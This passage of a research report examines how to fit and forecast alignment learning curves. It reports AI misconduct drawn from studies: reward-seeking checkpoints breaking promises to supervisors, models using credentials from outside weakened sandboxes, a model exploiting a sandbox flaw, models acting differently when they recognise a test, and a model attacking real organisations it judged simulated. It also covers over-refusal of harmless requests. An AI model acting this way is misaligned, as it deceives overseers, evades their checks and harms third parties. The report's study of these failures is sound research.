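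Real results show a similar trade-off. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that additional safety examples brought diminishing safety gains while refusals of harmless requests rose noticeably. *DataRx* found that safer models generally refused more harmless requests. But the kind of example can matter more than the number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusals, on the reasons for refusing, and on both, with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples. Training on reasons alone caused the fewest false refusals at every size.

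### Reward-seeking in one o3 run

A model can also behave well because it expects a reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to see in ordinary tests, because a model that seeks reward and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In that paper, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models become more sensitive to the grader's preferences as training continues.

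Their method changes what the model believes about the grader and observes how its behaviour changes. The researchers make two copies of a model and fine-tune each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For the first copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards double quotation marks in computer code and a developer that prefers single ones. For the second copy, they swap the two preferences. The grader gap is

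gap = (rate of double quotes in the first copy) − (rate of double quotes in the second copy)

A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader over the developer. The two preferences must conflict because, in early experiments with only one stated preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model could adopt the grader's style to please the user.

The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party for nearly all of them, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers also tried the method on a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, that model's average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the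 original model.

They then applied it to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), averages three choices of coding style over 14 tests. The gap between the grader and every other party grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between parties other than the grader, such as users and the developer, changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences.

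The most important result for safety is about honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to finish its task. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| What the documents say the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

From the earlier checkpoint to the later one, promise-breaking falls from 24% to 9% if the models believe that the grader rewards honesty, but more than doubles if they believe that it rewards finishing the task. The same training run therefore gives an improving or a worsening safety curve, depending on this belief. A developer who tests only models that expect a reward for honesty could miss the increase in promise-breaking.

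The difference in promise-breaking between the two beliefs, which grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, is more informative than the individual rates in this table. Those rates don't show how dishonest the model ordinarily is, because both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking at the early checkpoint, probably by drawing attention to honesty in general. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one late.

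These results can't establish the shape of the curve. The honesty tests cover only two checkpoints, and four checkpoints are too few to tell a steady rise from a sudden one. The apparent shape also depends on the vertical scale. Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds, because a gap in percentage points can't exceed 100. Suppose the log-odds gap grows steadily from 2 to 4, 6 and 8, with the two rates equally far above and below 50% at each checkpoint. In percentage points, the gap would be about 46, 76, 91 and 96, so it would seem to approach a plateau.

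The rise was clear on short programming tasks and on the promise test, but smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises and on tasks that included an ethical dilemma. The researchers examined alternative explanations, including that later checkpoints might absorb or recall the documents better, and concluded that none adequately explained the rise. But all the evidence about change during training comes from one run of one model, so it shows that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, but not how often it does.

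## Refitting and simulation studies: how many points a fit needs

Four checkpoints were too few to show how reward-seeking grew during the o3 run, but no fixed number of points would be enough for every curve. The number needed depends on how many constants the equation has, how noisy each point is, how wide a range of training the points cover, and whether the curve has begun to bend within that range. Three exact points determine an exponential with a floor, if the curve really is one, but even a thousand noisy points from the start of a run may be almost useless for estimating where the curve levels off.

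Most research on this problem concerns pretraining, where researchers train small models and use fitted equations, called scaling laws, to predict the loss (the average error in predicting text) of larger ones. Fitting is difficult in the same ways for safety training, because the equations are largely the same, but the numbers in these studies don't carry over. Pretraining loss is an average over a great many words and so has little sampling noise, whereas a harmful-answer rate may come from a few hundred prompts.

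### How many prompts separate two curves

In the opening example, a power law and an exponential both pass through harmful-answer rates of 40%, 20% and 10% at zero, 1,000 and 3,000 safety examples. At 7,000 examples, the power law predicts 5.0% and the exponential 8.5%. Suppose the power law is right, and the developer wants an 80% chance of rejecting the exponential, with a 5% risk of rejecting it if it is true. The number of test prompts needed at 7,000 examples is

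n = [(1.96 · √(q(1 − q)) + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (q − p)]²

where p is the power law's rate, q is the exponential's, and the constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution. The answer is about 440 prompts.

This calculation treats the first three rates as exact, but the developer's measurements of them also have sampling error. If each of the earlier tests also used 440 prompts, the exponential's forecast for 7,000 examples has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, about two-thirds of the gap between the two forecasts. Accounting for this error, the developer needs about 2,000 prompts in each of the four tests, if every test uses fresh prompts.

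Related prompts raise it further. If the 440 prompts are really 110 requests in four wordings each, and the answers to different wordings correlate at 0.5, they carry as much information as 176 independent prompts. Differences between seeds add error that more prompts cannot remove. If the true rate at 7,000 examples varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the developer needs at least three runs, even with unlimited prompts.

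Another candidate, the power law with an offset of 2,000 examples, passes through the same three points and predicts 6.2% at 7,000. Distinguishing 6.2% from 5.0% takes about 2,900 prompts, even if the earlier rates are exact. A power law with a free offset, exponent and floor can match any result between 5.0% and 8.5%, so no result in that range could count against it.

The formula gives the number of test prompts, not training examples. Viering and Loog cite work in which a power calculation that ignored the learning algorithm failed to predict how much training data a classifier needed.

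### Why the asymptote is the hardest to estimate

The table gives approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for different predictions after the first three tests of 440 prompts each, assuming that the fitted form is right. The exponential has a free floor. The power law has a free floor and exponent, with its offset fixed at 1,000 examples.

| Quantity | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
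| Rate at 2,000 examples | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Rate at 7,000 examples | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Rate at 31,000 examples | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| Floor | 2.4 | 9.8 |

The two forms are equally precise inside the fitting window. Outside it, the power law's standard error grows until it is almost as large as the last measured rate, so the data don't usefully constrain the floor. As in the ScaleRL fits, a change in the speed of approach can offset a change in the asymptote almost perfectly inside the window.

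A standard error measures the effect of noise on the fitted constants and leaves out the risk that the equation is wrong, so the exponential's smaller standard errors are not a reason to prefer it. If the power law is true, the rate at 31,000 examples is 1.25%, and the exponential's forecast of 8.45% is wrong by three of its own standard errors.

Spreading the tests over a wider range of example counts helps far more than adding prompts to each test. If the developer tests at zero, 3,000 and 31,000 examples, again with 440 prompts each, the standard error of the power law's floor drops from 9.8 points to about 1. Getting the same precision from tests at zero, 1,000 and 3,000 examples would take about 100 times as many prompts. But the developer has to pay for the 31,000-example run before learning whether it was worthwhile.

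The same problem appears in pretraining, even with far more data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to several independent samples, each based on 128 runs at sizes of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fitted laws agreed well near the data but diverged further out because their estimates of the irreducible error (the asymptote of the loss) varied greatly. Lourie and colleagues conclude that such estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to saturate.

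This uncertainty can decide which of two methods looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, one that normalises after each layer's main operation and one that normalises before it. When each version was fitted with its own asymptote, the first appeared to win at sizes beyond those tested. When the two shared an asymptote, the second stayed ahead. The researchers preferred the second because it did better at sizes close to those tested and was easier to tune. A developer who ranks two safety datasets by their fitted asymptotes faces the same difficulty, and the measured rates may be a better guide.

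### Seventy-five checkpoints of one run

A run of 7,500 steps with a test every 100 steps gives 75 checkpoints. Their results share sources of error, so having 75 points instead of five supports a curve less than it appears to. All 75 come from one seed and one ordering of the data, and usually from one set of test prompts. If those prompts happen to be unusually hard, the whole curve shifts.

Suppose a safety run has levelled off and the developer averages 75 checkpoint tests to estimate the floor. Each test has a sampling error of 1.3 points, and the true floor varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging reduces the sampling error to 0.15 points but leaves the seed error at 1 point. A developer who treats the checkpoints as independent would report an error nearly seven times too small. Spreading about the same number of tests over four runs would halve the true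 error, to about 0.5 points.

Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other because the model's weights change little between them. If random drift correlates at 0.9 between neighbours, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, 75 checkpoints estimate an average only about as precisely as four or five independent ones would.

An experiment on image classifiers shows how much dependence between data points can matter. In *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues (2021) fitted an equation with five constants to the error of networks after pruning, which removes some of their weights, and then refitted it to random subsets of the data. With 40 randomly chosen networks, the measures of the fit's accuracy varied between subsets by about one percentage point. Subsets of 15 configurations gave similar stability, but each configuration included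 every level of pruning, so these subsets contained roughly 420 networks. Those networks were not independent, because successive levels of pruning start from the same network, much as checkpoints come from the same run.

Forty points for five constants is still not a general rule, because Rosenfeld and colleagues already knew the right equation, which they had found and checked using 4,301 networks.

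Intermediate checkpoints are still worth using. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) collected training records for 485 pretrained models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws. Fits that included intermediate checkpoints predicted the largest model in a family much better than fits that used only final losses. The checkpoints improve the forecast by adding information about the curve's shape, but they don't justify a narrow error bar.

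For some model families, excluding checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens of training reduced prediction error from above 15% to between 4% and 10%. Losses at that stage often jump or temporarily get worse. A safety run may need a similar cutoff, but a developer should choose it before seeing which cutoff gives the most attractive forecast.

Choshen and colleagues recommend about five models as a safe minimum and prefer several small models to one large one, because a single bad run could spoil a fit. Cross-validation, which leaves out one part of the data at a time, did not identify the bad runs. Changing only the seed could change the loss by up to about 4%, which they treat as roughly the best accuracy to expect from a forecast. To save compute, they suggest giving each model a different size and seed instead of repeating one size. That works for predicting an average loss, but a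 developer releasing one particular safety-trained model also needs to know how much runs differ, which requires repeating at least one setting.

### Published laws that changed on refitting

The best-known refit concerns the Chinchilla scaling law. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. One of their three methods was to fit

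loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the asymptote.

Two years later, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted the equation. The asymptote moved from 1.69 to 1.82. The original constants imply that a model the size of Chinchilla should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the new ones imply about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 to train Chinchilla, in line with their other two methods.

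Both fits used the same functional form. The difference came from the fitting software, which averaged the errors over data points instead of adding them up. This made the result so small that the search for the best constants stopped too early. Rounding also introduced error for anyone who used the published constants. Shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens.

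The early stop also made the result look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval only 0.001 wide for the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a width of about 0.05 and calculated that the published precision would have required some 600,000 training runs. The original interval came from bootstrapping, which refits the equation to many random resamples of the data and measures how much the constants vary. The software stopped early on each refit, so the constants barely moved from their starting values.

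*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed the wider interval, finding a width of about 0.045 from 115 points in another Chinchilla graph. The interval became falsely narrow again when every refit started from the constants of the original fit, which is a common shortcut. Bootstrapped intervals for safety curves can be too narrow for the same reason.

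An uncertain constant does not always harm a forecast. In the refit, the standard error of B was 62% of its value, but B and β can change together with almost no effect on the predicted losses within the range of the data. Choshen and colleagues found a similar pattern across model families, where three combinations of the five constants accounted for 99.5% of their variation. They suggest that scaling laws may need fewer constants. The pattern could also arise because errors in one constant offset errors in another when fits are noisy. In either case, we can infer little from a single fitted exponent.

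*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 28 described how they had fitted their curves, and most did not report checking the law in any meaningful way. The papers that gave the number of data points used from four to several hundred, usually fewer than 50.

Li and colleagues then refitted laws to three data sets, changing one decision at a time. The result depended on the equation, the range of model sizes, the use of checkpoints and the starting values. On the recovered Chinchilla data, starting the search from the published constants gave nearly the published law, even though a search from thousands of starting points found a better fit. A researcher who starts from an earlier result can therefore appear to replicate it without testing it.

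Better software would not remove all the ambiguity. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training results, looked for constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure, and compared the resulting forecasts up to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the data set, the forecasts differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of that difference came from poor searching by the standard procedure, whose fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But on an artificial data set, the forecasts from two fits within 1% of the best possible error still differed by a factor of about 75.

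Mlodozeniec and Frei find the whole range of forecasts by dividing the space of possible constants into boxes and discarding each box they can prove contains no good fit. They then report the highest and lowest forecasts from the remaining boxes. This guards against accidentally picking one good fit out of many. But the method covers only one equation, and the 1% threshold isn't a confidence level, so the true value could still fall outside the range.

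### Spreading the points in more than one direction

Having many points doesn't help if two causes always change together. Suppose every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, so that D = 20N, and suppose α and β are equal. The Chinchilla equation then becomes

loss = E + (A + B / 20^α) / N^α

Researchers can determine the sum in brackets from the data, but not A and B separately, however many models they train. If the exponents are close but not equal, they can separate A and B in principle, but only with extremely precise measurements.

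Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, tested how much this matters with models of 5 to 77 million parameters. Their narrow design used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. Their wide design combined 10 model sizes with 12 data sizes and used a similar number of runs.

| Average R² | Narrow design | Wide design |
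|---|---|---|
| On the data used for fitting | 0.985 | 0.953 |
| On held-out models | 0.837 | 0.932 |

The wide design had lower held-out error than the narrow design in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, although the narrow design had looked better before the researchers tested its predictions. These comparisons repeated the fitting many times on the same training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 1,500 independent tests. In a small trial with 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, the wide design won only 19 of 30 comparisons. On public training results, which included larger models, wide subsets did no better than narrow ones of equal size at the researchers' usual threshold. The algebra holds at any scale, but the experiments don't show how large the benefit would be for a frontier model.

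Safety experiments often have the same defect. In Djuhera and colleagues' runs, the number of updates grew with the number of safety examples. Determining which of the two made the Qwen models worse would require runs with the same data and different numbers of passes.

Poor settings, such as a badly chosen learning rate, can also distort individual points. Lourie and colleagues kept the number of model sizes fixed and varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size before keeping the best. With 4 combinations, no scaling law was visible, and with 16, the law was too noisy to estimate. It was clear with 64 but accurate only with 256. Small models were the most sensitive to their settings, which may explain why other researchers had found scaling laws from small models unreliable.

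Safety studies rarely tune training settings separately for each data size. If different learning rates suit 1,000 and 10,000 examples, a curve made with a single rate partly reflects the mismatch. Lourie and colleagues also expect a few well-separated sizes to be much more informative than many similar ones, which agrees with the effect, described above, of moving a test to 31,000 examples.

### Ordinary machine-learning curves

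Older research on smaller models has much larger collections of curves, which plot error against the number of training examples. In the studies that Viering and Loog review, the power law with an asymptote often extrapolates best. It did so for decision trees and logistic regression on larger data sets, and for machine translation in 30 settings.

The exponential did best in a study of decision trees on 121 data sets. At least one equation fitted well on 86 of them, and the exponential had the lowest error on 64, compared with 13 for the power law. But the study measured only the fit to observed points, so it doesn't show which form would have forecast better.

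In what Viering and Loog call probably the most extensive study, four equations with four constants often performed about equally well on larger data sets. With enough points on the curve, two of them did better than the four-constant power law and exponential. One was the Weibull function, which fitted many people's learning on the moving-dots task. The other, which the review lists as MMF4, is the log-sigmoid written differently. Because its success comes from outside mathematics benchmarks and reinforcement learning, it is useful independent evidence that the log-sigmoid is a flexible description. It also shows that the extra flexibility helps only with enough data.

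Fitting the wrong functional form increases error even without extrapolation. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026) simulated five families of saturating curves with 20 points each. The average error was 0.038 for fits with the true equation and 0.053 for fits with a wrong one, and the worst choice of equation gave 0.078. A flexible method that assumed no particular equation did about as well as the true equation. Such methods work well for describing a safety curve within the observed range but are little help beyond it.

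Some curves don't follow any of these forms. For *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested more than 20 learning algorithms on 72 carefully chosen data sets, with 25 repeats at each training size. About 14% of the curves either got significantly worse with more data at some point or failed to show steadily diminishing returns. About 7% got worse and had not recovered by the last training size. Chance could account for up to 5 percentage points of such findings in the significance tests, so the true figures may be lower.

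The rate varied between algorithms, from 1.5% for decision trees to 28% for small neural networks and 58% for one type of support vector machine. Rescaling the inputs to a common range largely fixed the problem for the neural networks but not for most other algorithms. Widely spaced points can hide a dip, and the same tests found problems in only 8% of the curves in an earlier version of the database, which had a quarter as many training sizes.

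These percentages show that a reversal like the one in the Qwen models is not unusual enough for a developer to dismiss as noise. They don't give the chance that a safety curve will turn upwards, because the algorithms and tasks are too different. Smooth equations also fit curves with reversals badly. The typical squared error of a power-law fit was more than ten times larger for curves that got worse at some point than for those that didn't.

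Yan and colleagues also cite studies in which using fitted curves to choose between algorithms often did no better than picking the one that was ahead at the last measured size. A safety forecast should have to beat a similarly simple rule. For predicting a rate, the natural rule is to assume that the rate will not change.

### A procedure for fitting and forecasting

These results suggest the following procedure for an alignment learning curve:

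1. Fit several forms, including an exponential and a power law with free floors, a log-sigmoid, and one curve that can rise and then fall. Start each search from many different values.
2. Hold out the latest points, not a random selection, and make the test as demanding as the real forecast. To predict the result of four times as much training, fit only the first quarter of the existing run and predict its end. Compare the errors with those of a forecast of no change.
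3. Vary the fitting window by dropping some early points and then some late ones. A large shift, like that of the power-law asymptote in the longest ScaleRL run, means the forecast depends on the choice of window.
4. Resample whole test items and whole training runs, keeping all the checkpoints of each together, and refit from fresh starting values every time. If many items have rates near zero, model the distribution of rates across items, as Kazdan and colleagues did for repeated attempts.
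5. Penalise flexible equations for their extra constants.
6. Report the range of forecasts from every form and window that predicted the held-out points acceptably.

The penalty in the fifth step has to be severe when points are scarce. A common choice is the Akaike information criterion, which adds a fixed penalty for each constant and has a corrected version for small samples. With seven points, a four-constant curve scores better than a three-constant one under the corrected version only if it reduces the squared error about 400-fold, so seven points can rarely support four constants.

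More than one form can pass the holdout test, so passing it does not prove that a form is right. Tan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped equation to the first 30% of training steps on mathematics, and it closely matched the rest of each run. Their power law had also predicted later training well. Both forms would therefore stay in the reported range until longer runs separated them.

In the opening example, suppose the developer tests 440 prompts at 7,000 examples and gets 24 harmful answers, or 5.5%. The exponential predicts 8.5%, but this result doesn't rule it out once the developer allows for errors in the earlier tests. The forecasts for 31,000 examples still range from about 1% to 8%. If the developer repeats all four tests with 2,000 prompts each and gets the same percentages, the results rule out the exponential but not the power law with the larger offset, and the forecasts still range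 from about 1% to 5%.

The developer can then buy the data in stages. At 15,000 examples, the original power law predicts 2.5% and the one with the larger offset predicts 5.0%. If the earlier rates were exact, about 480 prompts would be enough to tell the two forecasts apart, compared with 2,900 at 7,000 examples. The developer would still have 16,000 examples left to buy or cancel.

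## Released models: forecasting alignment from one version to the next

The developer in the refusal example could buy data in stages and test after each one, because only the number of safety examples changed. People who follow released models can't control what changes between versions. They extend the trend in safety scores from earlier versions, but the horizontal axis is only a list of version numbers.

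### What changes between releases

Between two releases, a developer may change the model's size, pretraining text and training methods, as well as the tests. The amount of alignment training is rarely public. Anthropic publishes a long report called a system card with each Claude release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between the training summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and those in earlier cards.

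Capabilities also change between versions. The independent evaluator METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos models with the same number are one underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. A more capable model may understand a restriction better and also be better at getting around it, so a change in capability alone could raise or lower a safety score.

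Alignment doesn't improve steadily from one release to the next either. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to do so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. An equation in which misalignment can only fall is therefore a poor default for a sequence of releases.

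Some impressive-looking safety trends rest on only two data points, too few to distinguish exponential from linear growth. According to the UK government, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. AISI could still bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. If the time rose from 10 minutes to 400, for example, multiplying by 40 again predicts 11 days for the next generation, while adding another 390 minutes predicts 13 hours.

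### Boundaries from thousands of models

A large sample of models allows a much better test. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected about 5,000 existing evaluations, mostly of open-weight models, and evaluated about 2,400 more models. They asked what score a developer can expect to reach after post-training, given the compute used for pretraining. The six benchmarks cover mathematics, science, general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, but not safety.

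Each benchmark has its own fitted boundary, which 98% of post-trained models should fall on or below at any given level of pretraining compute. The boundary is a curve of the log-sigmoid form, with pretraining compute as the input. The fitting penalty counts a model above the boundary 49 times as much as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve up towards the best models while allowing a few outliers above it.

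Zhang and colleagues then divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models on or below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a loose standard because it allows 4% of new models to beat the boundary, twice as many as intended. A boundary that is too high always meets it, since the share can't exceed 100%.

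| Boundary | Average calibration error on the next period |
|---|---|
| Flat line that ignores compute | 3.6 points |
| Separate level for each range of compute | 2.8 points |
| Flexible rising curve | 2.4 points |
| Sigmoid | 2.2 points |

Compute clearly helps predict the attainable score, but the evidence for a sigmoid over other rising curves is weak. The flexible curve and the sigmoid had almost equal fitting penalties. Zhang and colleagues also tested each boundary only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so the tests show how well a boundary held over a few months, but not how well it forecasts scores at larger compute budgets.

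The boundary moved most on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, and less on the instruction-following benchmark. In the newer evaluations, which run to March 2026, the best models again beat the old mathematics boundary, mainly at high compute. In a separate fit to model size and release date, the attainable mathematics score for a 13-billion-parameter model rises from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Treating the early figure as a limit on small models would therefore have badly underestimated later ones.

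For the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, the same fit gives a rise from 15% to 52%, although its boundary against compute was stable. Both results can hold if newer models of a given size train on more text and so use more compute.

Base models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it on mathematics and instruction following, so post-training adds a lot on those two benchmarks. They are also the two whose boundaries moved. Alignment depends heavily on post-training too, but this is only indirect evidence that its boundaries will move.

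A safety version of this study would need many models tested in the same way. It should also fit the opposite end of the distribution, because the 98th percentile shows what the best recipes can attain, while a regulator may care more about how badly a released model could behave. The amount of testing may be manageable, since Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of the evaluation budget by carefully choosing which models to evaluate.

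### Three sandbox results

Developers often run AI agents in a sandbox, which closes off most of the surrounding computer system and the internet. Anthropic tested several models in deliberately weakened sandboxes and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives these results:

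| Model | Scenarios with use of outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The drop after Mythos 5 is too large to be due to chance in a test of any reasonable size. We can't tell from these numbers whether the rate has reached a floor near 3% or will keep falling toward zero.

The last two values are too close to show a trend. If Anthropic had used 1,000 independent scenarios per model, the difference of 0.2 points would have a standard error of 0.8, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 1.3. Reliably detecting a real fall of 0.2 points would take about 120,000 scenarios per model.

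Even exact rates would not show which functional form is right, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much relevant training separates the models. We assume here that only this training changed, and we count it from zero at Mythos 5. Each form in the table then passes exactly through all three rates if Mythos 5.2 had more of this training than Opus 5.5 by the amount listed for that form. The last column gives the forecast for a model with twice as much of this training as Mythos 5.2.

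| Form | Extra training for Mythos 5.2 over Opus 5.5 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential with a floor of zero | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Power law, 39% / (1 + x) | 7% | 1.6% |
| Exponential with a floor of 3% | 23% | 3.0% |

Any smoothly falling curve that starts at 39% and ends below 3.1% would fit equally well, because the two later models can be moved along the horizontal axis to meet it. Using version numbers as the axis fixes the models' positions, but arbitrarily. A least-squares line through the three equally spaced results predicts a rate of −21% for the next release.

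A future result of zero wouldn't prove that the behaviour had disappeared. If a model didn't show it in any of 300 independent scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

The three models also don't form a single line of versions. Opus and Mythos are different model families, and the sequence leaves out Mythos 5.1, which came between the two Mythos models. During external testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

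The level at which such a curve flattens depends on what counts as a failure. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help with the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then showed misaligned behaviour far less often than earlier models. A developer who counts every time a model reaches outside would see a much higher plateau than one who counts only misaligned behaviour.

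Simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules, reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A 96% reduction would lower a rate of 33% to 1.3% without further training. An apparent floor in the curve may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the model.

Anthropic now runs Siren on new models before release, partly to decide what to fix, which makes later results weaker evidence of a general trend. If developers write training data to correct failures on these scenarios, the score can improve faster than behaviour elsewhere, much as proxy reward can rise faster than gold reward. Testing models on scenarios that nobody uses to guide training would show whether this has happened.

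### When models recognise the test

A safety trend is also misleading if newer models are better at recognising tests and behave differently when they recognise one. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases in an AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

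A model can consider that it may be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic's audit comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. An investigator uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, and a judge model then scores whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists the share of transcripts in which it did: 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

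A simple calculation shows why the size matters. Let a be the share of scenarios in which the model recognises the test, w its failure rate in those scenarios and u its failure rate in the others. Then

measured rate = a · w + (1 − a) · u

Suppose the model never fails when it recognises the test, so w is zero. The measured 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 then implies these failure rates when it does not:

| Share of scenarios recognised as tests | Failure rate in the others |
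|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 92% | 39% |
| 96% | 78% |

With the audits' awareness figures of 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, the implied rates are 5.2% and 5.4%, so the small improvement from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2 becomes a small deterioration. In the 92% row, the implied rate for Mythos 5.2 would be no lower than the rate measured for Mythos 5. These implied rates are illustrative, because the awareness figures come from other tests and a model may recognise routine sandbox tasks as tests less often.

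The assumption that w is zero may also be wrong, and the bias can go in the opposite direction. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Believing it was in a test may have made the model more willing to attack. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated.

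Newer Claude models attacked less in replays of that incident and more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks.

To check whether better training explains the gap between old and new models, researchers could run the same scenarios on both, with and without the cues that reveal the test. If the gap stayed the same without the cues, better training would be the more likely explanation. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would not settle the question, because models can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the scenarios that arouse suspicion probably differ in other ways.

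### A record of low risk

Developers sometimes extrapolate without drawing a curve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One of its four supporting claims is that experience with earlier models makes this unlikely in the current ones. In curve-fitting terms, that claim is close to a forecast of no change. The report lists the main ways such a forecast could fail, including sudden changes with scale and more evaluation awareness than Anthropic believes.

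In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and its main concern about the alignment assessment was also evaluation awareness.

Anthropic also argues in the August report that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. If low risk depends on limited capability, the record of earlier models is a poor guide to the risk from more capable ones. Risk could even rise while the rate of bad behaviour in tests falls, if each remaining failure could do more damage.

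A long record of low-risk findings also proves little if the assessment method would often miss a high risk. Suppose a method indicates low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 80% of the time when it is high. Starting from even odds, three independent findings of low risk about the same kind of model raise the probability that the risk is low only to 63%. If the method missed high risk 10% of the time, they would raise it to 99.9%. Real findings from one method are not independent, since a blind spot in one assessment probably recurs in the next, so the record is even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

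### What more reinforcement learning might buy

Explicit forecasts of the gains from post-training tend to be about reasoning. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from better answers at a given length and how much comes from longer answers. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base model.

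Ord plotted benchmark scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens in the models' answers. The reasoning model's scores followed a straight line, and the base model's score lay slightly below it. The vertical gap between the base model's score and the line is the gain at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

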